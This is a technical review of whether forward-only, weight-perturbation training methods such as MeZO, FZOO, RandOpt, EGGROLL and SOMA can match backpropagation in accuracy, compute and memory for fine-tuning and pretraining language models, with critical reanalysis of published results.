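In the paper's headline result, MeZO came within 1% of Adam or beat it on 7 of the 11 tasks, but this count uses the best of three MeZO variants for each task. The variant that trains all the weights did so on six. On COPA and ReCoRD, Adam left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning, so MeZO's lead there is due more to the weak baseline than to MeZO. On CB, BoolQ, WIC and MultiRC, MeZO trailed by 9 to 16 points.

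On RoBERTa-large, the MeZO runs took 100,000 steps and the Adam runs took 1,000. With 512 examples per label, MeZO reached 93.3% on SST-2, compared with Adam's 93.9%, and 83.0% on SNLI, compared with Adam's 88.7%. The study had no full fine-tuning results for its largest models, which have 30 and 66 billion weights. MeZO usually improved them a lot, though the 66-billion-weight model's score on RTE fell from 67.2% to 66.4%.

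With batches of equal size, 32 and 100 times as many steps take about 21 and 67 times as much compute. If each MeZO step made 1/(r + 2) of the progress of an Adam step, as the bound suggests for n = 1, the step ratios of 32 and 100 would give an r between 30 and 98. This estimate is rough because Malladi and colleagues fixed the number of steps in advance, Adam may have needed fewer, and MeZO often ended with a lower score. But the slowdown was clearly far below 13 billion.

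### Searching fewer directions

Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO converged at a similar rate whether it trained all the weights or used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. For the 66-billion-weight model, LoRA trains 19 million weights, about 3,500 times fewer. They see the similar rates as further support for the effective rank, since training fewer weights might otherwise be expected to make MeZO learn faster.

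There is another possible reason. When r is much larger than n, the bound gives a decrease per perturbation of about

‖g‖² / (2 tr(H))

If the program perturbs only some of the weights, the gradient and the trace cover only those weights. A random tenth of the weights would account for about a tenth of both ‖g‖² and the trace, so their ratio would stay the same. Perturbing fewer weights helps only if the chosen weights account for a larger share of the squared gradient than of the curvature.

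Such weights are hard to find without a backward pass. Wang, Chen and Tang, in *CurvZO*, use estimated curvature to choose which weights to perturb, and point out that each measurement provides only one number to guide the choice. Seung, Lee and Ko (2026), in *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-tuning*, still perturb broadly but learn which directions to perturb more, and store what they learn in low-rank form. They report higher accuracy and faster convergence than earlier zeroth-order methods. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) also estimates curvature from loss values, and its method converged faster than MeZO on OPT-13B.

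*Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) restricts the trained matrices to a fixed rank. At rank 16, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 degrees of freedom instead of 16.8 million. In the paper's convergence bound, the number of steps grows with the degrees of freedom, so the restriction could reduce the number of steps by a factor of up to 128. But a large transformer contains hundreds of such matrices, so tens of millions of dimensions remain, far more than the effective rank that MeZO's results suggest.

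### Adapting the step size

Dang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FZOO*, found a larger improvement by changing how far each step goes. FZOO measures the loss at N perturbed points and at the current weights, and estimates the gradient from the one-sided differences. It then divides the update by the standard deviation σ of the N losses:

w ← w − η ĝ/σ

For small ε, σ is close to ε‖∇L‖, so the program can estimate the length of the gradient from losses it has already computed. FZOO takes longer steps where the loss is flat and shorter ones where it is steep, without storing any gradient history.

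Dang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on six tasks with 16 examples per label. Average accuracy was 71.4% for FZOO, 67.4% for MeZO and 74.9% for full fine-tuning with backpropagation. FZOO needed about 18 times fewer forward passes than MeZO, which brought it close to Adam's speed. Across a wider range of models and tasks, FZOO needed about three times fewer forward passes than MeZO and its accuracy was 3% higher on average. The comparison with Adam counts one Adam step as four forward passes. FZOO's compute would be a third higher relative to Adam's if each Adam step were counted as three forward passes, the figure for transformers.

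FZOO's random directions are no better than MeZO's, and one-sided differences save at most a factor of two. Most of the 18-fold gain therefore probably comes from better step sizes, which would mean that MeZO's fixed learning rate was far too small on these tasks. Theory does not yet explain the speed, since FZOO's convergence bound requires a step size proportional to 1/d.

### Neural Thickets

In March 2026, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, reported that large pretrained models need no gradient estimate at all to improve on many tasks. Random changes to the weights often raise the score directly. They define the solution density as the probability that a perturbation improves a model's score s by at least a margin m:

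δ(m) = P[s(w + σz) ≥ s(w) + m]

One experiment tested 500 perturbations of each Qwen2.5 model, with σ = 0.001. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of perturbed models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% at 0.5 billion weights to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that gained at least five points also grew with model size. Perturbations that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

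The share of perturbations that improve the score would be one half in any number of dimensions if the score changed linearly with the weights, because z would raise the score whenever −z lowered it. Curvature reduces the share by lowering the average score of the perturbed models. The shares above one half also include ties, and the models sampled their answers at random, which changes the scores even without a perturbation. The trend with model size therefore mainly suggests that random perturbations of this magnitude stop damaging models that are large enough, as one would expect if most directions are nearly flat.

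Gan and Isola turned the finding into a method called RandOpt. It tries 5,000 perturbations, scores each on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50. All 50 resulting models then answer each question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on Countdown from 64.8% to 85.0%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 68.5% with equal training compute, but its model answered each question only once. With voting over 50 answers, the trained baselines reached about 79%. On classifying chemical reactions, GRPO scored 51.0% without voting, compared with 43.0% for RandOpt.

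Some of the gains come from fixing the format of the answer. For a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights on GSM8K, 19.0% of the test answers became correct only because they now had the required format, and 12.3% because the model now solved the problem. RandOpt did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and models without pretraining still scored near zero with it.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They gave each of many copies of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, by adding noise to the scores from which it picks the next token. They selected the best copies and let them vote, as in RandOpt. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they report these accuracies:

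| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 |
| RandOpt, 5,000 perturbations | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| Random token preferences, 1,000 trials | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 |
| Voting over random samples from the original model | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| One model with the average weights of the selected copies | 68.4 | 87.6 | 62.0 |

Voting explains most of the improvement, since voting over samples from the original model works nearly as well. Averaging the selected weights into one model, which is the closest of these methods to a gradient step, gained less than two points on Countdown and lost a little on MATH-500. Selection matters more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers are too unreliable to vote on. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to seven billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

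Many of the selected perturbations also score well only by chance. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 perturbations on each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of GSM8K problems, and tested them on another set. On average, only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original model, and for 6 of the 18 models none did.

Fine-tuning by random perturbation can succeed even when none of the perturbed models is better than the current one. In the reward experiments of Dailey and colleagues, the share of perturbed models that beat the current model fell to zero during training, yet the weighted average of the perturbations kept improving it. The perturbed models all scored lower because, for changes of that size, curvature lowered the score more than even a good direction raised it. But the differences between their scores still indicated which directions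 were better.

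## Is the memory saved in fine-tuning worth the extra compute?

Fine-tuning with forward passes alone takes about as much memory as running the model. On one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes, Malladi and colleagues could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights using MeZO, but only one with 2.7 billion using backpropagation with Adam. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) argues that a small device that can run a model can also fine-tune it with MeZO, because MeZO stores no activations for a backward pass and no optimizer state.

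### What fills the difference

Backpropagation with Adam has to store the activations and, for each weight, one gradient value and two running averages. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights, gradient and averages take 16 bytes per weight, or 43 gigabytes for 2.7 billion weights, not counting activations. MeZO needs memory for the weights, which take two bytes each in 16-bit arithmetic, and for running a forward pass.

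Malladi and colleagues measured peak memory on MultiRC, a reading task with texts of about 400 tokens:

| Model | MeZO, or inference alone | Prefix tuning with Adam | All weights with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 4 GB | 19 GB | 27 GB |
| 2.7 billion | 7 GB | 29 GB | 55 GB |
| 6.7 billion | 14 GB | 46 GB | 156 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 158 GB | 316 GB |
| 30 billion | 58 GB | 315 GB | 633 GB |

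Prefix tuning trains a few added vectors in each layer and freezes everything else. This removes nearly all of the gradient and optimizer state, but the error signal still has to pass down through the layers, so most of the activations have to stay in memory.

The headline 12-fold memory saving comes from the 13-billion-weight model and is probably too high. Every figure above 80 gigabytes is close to the full capacity of the GPUs used, such as 316 out of 320 or 633 out of 640. Malladi and colleagues read these figures from Nvidia's monitoring tool, which also counts memory that the training software has reserved but may not need. The saving was about seven- or eightfold for the two models that fitted on one GPU with Adam. Dang and colleagues nevertheless cite the 633 gigabytes as a reason to avoid the backward pass.

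The baseline also stored every activation. In a separate test on RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per batch, inference needed 0.3 gigabytes beyond the weights, the forward gradient needed 0.8, and backpropagation needed 24. The gradient of this 350-million-weight model takes only 1.4 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, so activations must have used most of the 24 gigabytes, and checkpointing can reduce the memory they need.

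Malladi and colleagues compared MeZO with checkpointing only in theory. They argue that MeZO takes less compute at the same memory, because checkpointing must recompute more as it uses less memory. But this comparison is per step, and MeZO needs many more steps. They also concede that checkpointing is more broadly useful, since it gives the exact gradient, while MeZO's estimate works only for fine-tuning with a prompt.

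### Where MeZO saved GPU time

MeZO took half as many GPU-hours as Adam on the 30-billion-weight model, although it took 32 times as many steps. Multiplying the measured time per step by the number of steps and GPUs gives the following totals:

| Model | MeZO, 20,000 steps | Adam, 625 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 4.5 GPU-hours | 0.14 GPU-hours |
| 2.7 billion | 7.8 GPU-hours | 0.23 GPU-hours |
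| 13 billion | 15 GPU-hours | 9.5 GPU-hours |
| 30 billion | 33 GPU-hours | 63 GPU-hours |

When both methods fit on one GPU, MeZO took more than 30 times as long. MeZO had an advantage at 30 billion weights because the backpropagation run used its hardware poorly. That run spread the model over eight GPUs, gave each GPU one example at a time, and spent much of its time on communication. At 400 tokens per example, each GPU performed about 1.6 trillion FLOPs per second, while MeZO's single GPU performed about 130 trillion. MeZO's whole run took about 43 times as many FLOPs, partly because its batches were twice as large. Malladi and colleagues say that the time saving depends heavily on the implementation.

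### A test against checkpointed backpropagation

Panchal and colleagues ran the missing comparison by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion, four BERT and RoBERTa models with 110 to 355 million, and Qwen 2 VL, which has 7 billion weights and also processes images. They used five text tasks and two tasks with questions about pictures for the large models.

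The main experiments froze the model's weights, stored them in four bits each, and trained only rank-1 adapters. This setting favours perturbation because it keeps d, the number of trainable weights perturbed at once, small (typically about 100,000). The experiments compared three forms of backpropagation, seven zeroth-order methods and six versions of the forward gradient, 16 methods in all. Most of the perturbation methods used one perturbation per update, while the multi-perturbation versions used 10 and some tests used up to 50. Checkpointed backpropagation and the perturbation methods used the same batch sizes, and each experiment ran three times.

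The 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference version give the same headline results. According to Panchal and colleagues, checkpointed backpropagation was up to 31.1 percentage points more accurate, converged up to 34.8% faster and took up to 3.8 times less compute, at comparable memory. The main accuracies were:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Backpropagation | Two-point estimator, 1 perturbation | Two-point estimator, 10 perturbations | Forward gradient, 1 perturbation |
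|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 23.5 | 94.2 | 73.6 | 86.7 | 80.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 51.6 | 88.3 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 52.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.3 | 54.3 | 36.3 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.1 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 55.8 |
| VQAv2 (pictures) | 73.2 | 87.1 | 77.6 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| TextVQA (text in pictures) | 71.1 | 98.5 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 78.3 |

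Perturbation learned something on every task, but on BoolQ, MultiRC and TextVQA it achieved only a small part of the improvement that backpropagation did.

### What the factor of 3.8 measures

Panchal and colleagues count a run as converged when its own accuracy levels off, however low that accuracy is. The factor of 3.8 therefore compares a backpropagation run that ended at 94.2% with a perturbation run that ended at 73.6%. The full figures for Llama 3.1 on AGNews make the trade clearer:

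| Method | Final accuracy | Compute relative to backpropagation | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpointed backpropagation | 94.2% | 1 | 4.6 hours | 11.7 GB |
| 1 perturbation per update | 73.6% | 3.9 | 5.9 hours | 6.0 GB |
| 1 perturbation per batch, averaged over 100 batches | 85.8% | 33 | 50 hours | 6.0 GB |
| 10 perturbations per update, one after another | 86.7% | 37 | 56 hours | 6.0 GB |

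Getting from 73.6% to 86.7% took almost ten times as much compute again, and no zeroth-order run reached backpropagation's 94.2%. The compute needed to match backpropagation on this task is therefore unknown, but for the methods tested it is more than 37 times what backpropagation used. For OPT-13B on school mathematics, training with one perturbation per update took 5.3 times as much compute as backpropagation and 12 times as long. On VQAv2, the perturbation run levelled off after 14 hours, compared with 21 for backpropagation, but it was almost ten points less accurate.

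Each update with one perturbation took two thirds of the compute of a checkpointed gradient, which agrees with the earlier FLOP counts. With frozen weights, checkpointing raises the compute for an exact gradient from 4d to 6d FLOPs per token, and a perturbation pair takes 4d. (Here d counts all the model's weights, including the frozen ones, because every pass uses them.) Perturbation took 5.8 times as many updates, so its total compute was 3.9 times as high.

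The equal-curvature formula would have predicted about 100,000 times as many updates for 100,000 trainable weights. The difference in final accuracy explains part of this discrepancy, since a run that stops early appears to need little compute. The optimizer may explain another part. Both runs used AdamW, which rescales noisy and accurate gradients to updates of similar size, so the number of updates before accuracy levels off may depend more on the learning rate than on how accurate the gradient estimate is.

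A low effective rank would also reduce the gap, as it seems to in MeZO's experiments. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) studied the matrix of inner products between the gradients of different training examples, using the model's internal vectors in place of gradients for part of the analysis. They report an effective rank between 1.5 and 5.2 for every model and token position they tested. If the curvature of the loss had the same effective rank, training with one perturbation per update would need about 4 to 7 times as many updates as backpropagation. The measured ratio of 5.8 is within that range, but this could be a coincidence because the two runs ended at such different accuracies.

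### Were the zeroth-order runs as good as they could be?

Panchal and colleagues started with fairly large learning rates to measure the shortest possible time to convergence. Large rates leave more noise in the weights, so slower runs might have reached higher accuracies. Their MeZO run on Llama 3.1 reached 58.2% on BoolQ. Malladi and colleagues had reached 73.8% using MeZO with adapters on OPT-13B, an older model that reached only 77.1% with backpropagation. The experiments differ in their data and adapters, but a 15-point gap in favour of the weaker model suggests that the zeroth-order runs could have been tuned better.

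The same doubt applies to the most dramatic result. As Panchal and colleagues trained more of OPT-13B's weights on AGNews, zeroth-order accuracy fell from 71.0% with rank-1 adapters to 64.1% at rank 128 and 32.4% with all the weights. Guessing among the four topics would give about 25%, and backpropagation reached 96.7% with all the weights. Yet Malladi and colleagues had trained all the weights of OPT-13B with MeZO and reached 91.4% on film reviews. The difference is probably due to the prompt. The plain zeroth-order method in the newer study used a separate output layer instead of a prompt, and MeZO also fails without a prompt.

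Other failures are harder to attribute to tuning. Besides the spikes under AdamW described earlier, the forward gradient produced invalid numbers on OPT-6.7B with adapters of rank 16 or more. Attempts to choose better perturbations often made results worse. One method perturbed only the largest 1% of the weights and scored below plain perturbation on most tasks. Panchal and colleagues think that noise in the early updates distorted its choice of weights. Results also depended on the size of the perturbations. Reducing their variance to a tenth of its best value lowered the two-point estimator's score by almost 14 points.

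To test whether slow software was to blame, they wrote their own forward-gradient code for a network with 25,348 weights. It reduced the time per update from 5.5 to 4.0 milliseconds, but training still took 79 seconds, compared with 9 for backpropagation, and the final error was about 40 times as high.

### How comparable was the memory?

Checkpointed backpropagation used 11.7 gigabytes on Llama 3.1 and 14.4 on OPT-13B, while the two-point zeroth-order estimator used 6.0 and 9.0. The forward gradient used 12.2 and 15.8, so "comparable memory" describes it better than it describes zeroth-order training. Zeroth-order training lost its memory advantage on Llama 3.1 when it ran ten perturbations in parallel, which took 17.3 gigabytes.

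Much of the remaining gap comes from the batch size of 40. Activations took up 1.3 gigabytes in the zeroth-order run, which leaves about 4.7 for the stored model. Checkpointed backpropagation needed about 7 gigabytes beyond the model. Nearly all of that must have been activations, because the gradient and optimizer state of such small adapters take up only a few megabytes. Processing the 40 texts in five groups of eight and adding up the gradients would give the same result with the same number of FLOPs, and would reduce backpropagation's total to about 6.1 gigabytes. The same change would reduce the zeroth-order run to about 5.0, so the saving would shrink from almost 6 gigabytes to about 1.

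### Running the measurements on an inference server

*LLM Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning is an Inference Workload* (2026), by Zelin Li and Caiwen Ding, addresses the complaint that MeZO is slow. It points out that zeroth-order training consists mostly of scoring texts with slightly different weights, which is more like the work of an inference server than that of a training program. Fine-tuning was substantially faster when the loss measurements ran on such a server than when they ran in a conventional training program.

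The revised version, *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, breaks down the gain for one training step on a model with 14 billion weights:

| Cumulative change | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Full-rank perturbations, written into the weights | 911 ms |
| Low-rank perturbations | 516 ms |
| Less frequent merging of updates into the weights | 304 ms |
| Loss measurements on the inference server | 205 ms |
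| No computation on padding | 98 ms |

Padding, the filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length, made up 21% to 53% of the tokens in seven common tasks.

The method builds on LOZO, a low-rank variant of MeZO from *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024). Its steps were 2.1 to 9.9 times as fast as those of LOZO's published code on film reviews, depending on the model. On BoolQ, where forward passes take up more of each step because the texts are longer, steps were three times as fast for OPT-13B.

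These speed-ups are measured against other zeroth-order programs. The training algorithm still needs the same number of steps and loss measurements, so the FLOP comparison with backpropagation doesn't change. Backpropagation can also skip padding, so it can get some of the same gain. In the study by Panchal and colleagues, there was little overhead to remove, because a zeroth-order update on Llama 3.1 already took about two thirds as long as a backpropagation update with checkpointing, as expected from the FLOP count.

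The work does correct an unfair impression of zeroth-order methods. Of 22 later methods with public code, 18 are built on MeZO's code, so many published timings probably include the same waste. The work also lets training run on a server that is handling user requests. When Li and Ding added weight updates to a background load of inference requests, the server handled about 99% as many user requests as before. That small slowdown reflects only the updates, since the forward passes were already part of the background load. Still, a company with idle inference servers could fine-tune on them without setting up a separate training system.

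### Other ways to save memory

Backpropagation has become much less demanding since MeZO appeared. The measurements for 13-billion-weight OPT models come from different tasks and batch sizes, but the differences are large enough to compare:

| Method | Memory |
|---|---|
| Adam, all weights | 316 GB |
| Adam, prefix tuning | 158 GB |
| MeZO, 16-bit weights | 26 GB |
| Checkpointed backpropagation, adapters on 4-bit weights | 14.4 GB |
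| Two-point estimator, adapters on 4-bit weights | 9.0 GB |

Adapters remove most of the gradient and optimizer state, quantisation shrinks the stored weights, and checkpointing shrinks the activations. Together they bring backpropagation's memory use below MeZO's original figure, so MeZO's advantage of 30 billion weights to 2.7 billion on one GPU no longer holds. At four bits each, even 66 billion weights take only 33 gigabytes, which leaves 47 on an 80-gigabyte GPU for everything else.

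Zeroth-order methods can use quantised weights too. *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two to save memory on weights, gradients and optimizer state. Quantisation therefore lowers the memory needs of both zeroth-order methods and backpropagation, and they again differ mostly in the memory they use for activations.

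Kowsher and Chen reduce activation memory by backpropagating through only some of the tokens. The model processes the whole text, but the program stores activations only for those tokens, which in a language model are the last 100 to 500. Later tokens' activations can depend on everything before them, so these tokens should carry the most useful training signal. Storing activations for a quarter of the tokens reduces activation memory by about three quarters. On questions about pictures, the method lowered total GPU memory by up to 19%, or 31 gigabytes, and gave higher accuracy than backpropagating through the full sequence. It also works with adapters.

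### When only forward passes fit

Forward passes are the only option when a device has room for the model but not for the checkpoints and gradients. That range of memory sizes can be narrow. When OPT-30B, which has 48 layers of width 7,168, trains in 16-bit arithmetic on one text of 400 tokens, the checkpoints take 0.28 gigabytes. Like MeZO, backpropagation can use plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state. The program can then apply each layer's gradient as soon as it is computed, so it holds only about 1.2 gigabytes of layer gradients at a time. Working memory and the gradient of the word embeddings bring the total to between 2 and 3 gigabytes, on top of the 60 for the weights. By this estimate, backpropagation could train all 30 billion weights on the same 80-gigabyte GPU as MeZO, although plain gradient descent may train less well than Adam.

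With adapters on 4-bit weights, the range of devices that need forward-only training is narrower still. An 8-billion-weight Llama model takes about 4 gigabytes, and the checkpoints for a text of 2,048 tokens add about 0.5 gigabytes. Recomputing one layer and handling the output probabilities takes some more, depending on the software. Only a device with about a gigabyte or less left after loading the weights would have to rely on forward passes alone.

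Backpropagation can work even on phones, where saving memory matters most. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) compares backpropagation with MeZO on models of up to 4 billion weights, using rank-16 adapters. In simulations on ordinary text, MeZO still had a higher test loss and lower accuracy after 100 times as many steps. For most fine-tuning, then, the memory saved is not worth the extra compute.

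The case for saving memory this way is strongest for very long texts, because splitting a batch into single texts doesn't help when one text is already too large. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the checkpoints of the 8-billion-weight model would take 26 gigabytes, more than six times the size of its 4-bit weights, while a forward pass needs activations for only about one layer at a time. Before giving up the exact gradient, though, engineers can place fewer checkpoints, move them to the computer's main memory, or backpropagate through only the last part of the text.

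## What happens when language models are pretrained by perturbing weights?

Researchers have trained small language models from scratch using only forward passes. These runs took far more compute than backpropagation, and most levelled off at losses that backpropagation reaches early in training.

### Why training from scratch is harder

A pretrained model already predicts text well, so fine-tuning only has to adjust how it uses what it has learned. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the model has to learn everything from spelling to facts. With 32,000 possible tokens, its initial loss is about log 32,000 = 10.4. MeZO's theory assumes that earlier training has left only a few sharply curved directions in the loss, but a randomly initialised model has had no earlier training.

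The length of the run matters too. If perturbation needs 100 times as many steps as backpropagation, a ten-minute fine-tuning job would take about 17 hours, which may be acceptable, but a one-month pretraining run would take more than eight years.

There is also evidence that pretraining gradients have a richer structure. Allaire, Le Digabel and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models*, compared the gradients of GPT-2 in fine-tuning and pretraining. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and its singular values σᵢ show how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They count the important directions with the participation ratio:

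(Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴

For a matrix with one singular value of 100 and nineteen of 60, the participation ratio is 17.8, close to the matrix's rank of 20. A handful of singular values soon dominated in fine-tuning on Shakespeare, but in pretraining the participation ratio rose to roughly 30% of the layer width.

The effective rank of the curvature, not the rank of the gradient, determines how many perturbations training needs. Independent perturbations that favour no direction estimate a gradient equally well whether it has one large singular value or hundreds. But the high rank of pretraining gradients is a problem for methods such as LOZO, which search the same low-rank subspace for many steps, because that subspace misses most of the gradient.

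### EGGROLL's integer-only model

Sarkar and colleagues designed a language model for fast inference, without requiring that backpropagation could train it. It is a recurrent network with 6 layers of width 256, and all its weights are 8-bit integers. It has no activation functions, so its only nonlinearity comes from the integer arithmetic, which clips every result to the range from −127 to 127. The model reads text from the MiniPile dataset one character at a time and predicts the next character.

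EGGROLL, the low-rank method described earlier, trains this model without floating-point arithmetic on the GPU. The program adds up the perturbations, giving each a sign according to which network in its mirrored pair predicted better. When the sum for a weight passes a threshold, the program moves that weight by one integer step. It raises the threshold over time, so after 1,000 updates only about 6% of the weights change at each update.

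The threshold comes from the distribution the sums would have if every comparison were a coin toss. Sarkar and colleagues observe that about as many weights pass it as would pass by chance. The sum for a typical weight must therefore be mostly noise, and the model learns from a slight bias spread over millions of weights.

Each update used 100 characters from each of 16 sequences, and population sizes ranged from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2, which resembles MeZO, did much worse than larger ones. The best run reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), reached 3.58.

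The transformer's result is a weak baseline. The two losses are 2.36 and 2.48 nats (natural-log units) per byte, while a recurrent network that Chaubard and colleagues trained by backpropagation reached about 1.01 nats, or 1.46 bits. That network had 8.3 million weights, somewhat more than the 4.9 million in Sarkar and colleagues' network, and it was trained on different text, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of two bits. Plain SGD probably explains much of it, since transformers are normally trained with Adam or AdamW. EGGROLL's integer rule moves all the selected weights by the same amount regardless of the size of their derivatives, which is closer to Adam's rescaling than to plain SGD. The comparison between EGGROLL and the transformer therefore changes the architecture, the number format and the optimizer as well as the source of the gradient.

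The compute was also very unequal. The 180-fold gap in GPU-hours mentioned earlier probably understates the difference in arithmetic. A forward pass takes about 10 million operations per character. If the transformer also read 100 characters per sequence, one update took:

| | Characters processed | Operations per character | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGGROLL, 1,048,576 networks | 105 million | 10 million (forward) | 10¹⁵ |
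| Backpropagation | 1,600 | 29 million (forward and backward) | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

By this estimate, EGGROLL used about 22,000 times as many operations per update. The ratio in GPU-hours is smaller, partly because 1,600 characters are far too few to use a GPU fully and because 8-bit integer operations are faster than the transformer's 32-bit ones.

Sarkar and colleagues present the run as a way to use extra compute to get a better model when data is limited. But extra compute could also improve the results of backpropagation, through a larger transformer, a better optimizer or more passes over the data. Their experiment is stronger evidence that perturbing weights is a flexible method, because it trained a network that ordinary backpropagation can't handle directly.

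The population was also unusually large for the size of the model, with 524,288 mirrored pairs, or one for every nine weights. By the earlier formula, the estimate's cosine with the exact gradient is at most about 0.3. With a billion weights, the same population would give about 0.02, and keeping one pair for every nine weights would take more than 100 million pairs per update. Larger populations also needed larger batches of text. In further tests, the smallest batch that gave nearly the best loss for a population was about one sequence per 4,096 networks. At that ratio, the largest population would have needed 256 sequences, not 16, to show its full benefit.

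### Splitting the model into separate experts

Chaubard and colleagues reduce the number of weights that affect each loss measurement. Their method, SOMA, sorts 100 billion bytes of web text into clusters by topic and trains a separate recurrent network, called an expert, on each cluster. When the model is in use, it averages the predictions of up to four experts.

Giving each of four experts its own loss, instead of summing the losses, cut the squared error of the gradient estimate to about a quarter.

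Using separate losses improved learning much less than it improved accuracy. Starting from the same weights, with the same data and perturbations, 1,000 updates with separate losses gave a test loss 0.035 nats per byte lower than 1,000 updates with a summed loss. In a repeat of the test late in training, at a much lower learning rate, the difference after 10,000 updates was only 0.0003 nats per byte.

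The main comparison gave each model of about 8.4 million weights roughly 150 GPU-hours on RTX 5090 GPUs:

| Model | Perturbation pairs per update | Updates | Test loss (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 64 each | 65,000 | 1.76 |
| Undivided | 64 | 30,000 | 2.00 |
| Undivided | 256 | 1,320 | 2.11 |
| Undivided | 1,024 | 839 | 2.00 |
| EGGROLL | 524,288 | 7,400 | 2.21 |

On WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia articles that none of the models had trained on, the two experts again did best and EGGROLL worst.

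About half of the experts' lead over the undivided model came from speed. They completed 2.2 times as many updates per GPU-hour, because the smaller networks ran more efficiently and exchanged no data during training. After 30,000 updates each, the experts had a loss of 1.87, compared with 2.00 for the undivided model.

EGGROLL's last place is weak evidence about large populations. Chaubard and colleagues reproduced it in 32-bit arithmetic with a different kind of recurrent network. They trained their own models with Adam and computed the exact derivative for the output layer, whereas EGGROLL had to learn that layer by perturbation too.

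### What the flat population result means

The three undivided runs tested very different numbers of perturbations, so their similar results don't show that population size makes no difference. The run with a population of 64 tested 1.9 million pairs in total, the run with 1,024 tested 0.86 million, and the run with 256 tested 0.34 million. The larger populations ran on 16 or 32 GPUs, and the totals in GPU-hours include time spent communicating and waiting.

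The population of 1,024 therefore did more than twice as well per perturbation as the population of 64. The learning rate may explain this. In theory, smaller populations need smaller steps, but all three runs started with the same rate, 0.0025. In a separate short search with 64 perturbations, the best rate was 0.00125, the lowest tried. The steps in the run with a population of 64 were probably too large for the noise in its gradient estimates.

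A larger population can also make training more efficient by using idle GPU capacity, though these gains end once the GPU is busy. With eight experts of only 33,000 weights each, raising the population from 64 to 1,024 lowered the validation loss from 1.77 to 1.69 and cut GPU-hours from 1,420 to 1,070. Each update used sixteen times as many perturbations but took only 2.8 times as long, because the smaller population had left much of the GPU idle.

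### The backpropagation control

An appendix to the SOMA paper compares these models with models trained by backpropagation through time, which applies the chain rule across all the steps of a recurrent network. The losses below are in nats per byte on the same validation set. Hardware and training settings differed between the methods.

| Model | Perturbation, 50 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 50 GPU-hours | Perturbation, 100 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 100 GPU-hours |
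|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 2.12 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| Two experts | 1.94 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| Eight experts | 2.09 | 1.18 | 2.02 | 1.18 |

At 100 GPU-hours, the undivided model trained by backpropagation had a loss about one nat per byte lower than the one trained by perturbation. This means it gave the correct next byte 2.8 times as much probability, on a geometric average.

Splitting the model into separately trained experts made results worse with backpropagation, because the experts can't share what they learn and each has fewer weights. With perturbation, the benefits of lower noise and faster updates outweighed these losses for two experts, but eight did not do nearly as well as two.

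Using much more compute didn't close the gap. Chaubard and colleagues trained 256 tiny experts by perturbation for 41,900 GPU-hours, by which time each had gone through its own data about 700 times, and reached a validation loss of 1.71. Backpropagation reached 1.02 in 50 GPU-hours, less than an eight-hundredth of the compute. No perturbation run came near that loss, so the compute needed to match backpropagation is unknown.

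After 10,000 updates, the variance of the gradient estimates in these tiny experts was 118 times lower than in the undivided model, but it was still 268 times the squared length of the gradient.

### Attempts with transformers

In 2025, Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues, in *Zeroth Order Optimization for Pretraining Language Models*, pretrained a small Llama 2 transformer with 20 million weights on eight GPUs. They used plain SGD with a fixed learning rate for both exact and estimated gradients:

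| Gradient | Final loss | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 8.02 | 2.5 hours | 21.2 GB |
| 1 perturbation per update | diverged | 1.5 hours | 3.2 GB |
| 20 perturbations per update | 8.17 | 30 hours | 3.3 GB |

The loss fell only when each update used at least three perturbations. Using more gave only logarithmic gains, while training time grew in proportion to the number of perturbations.

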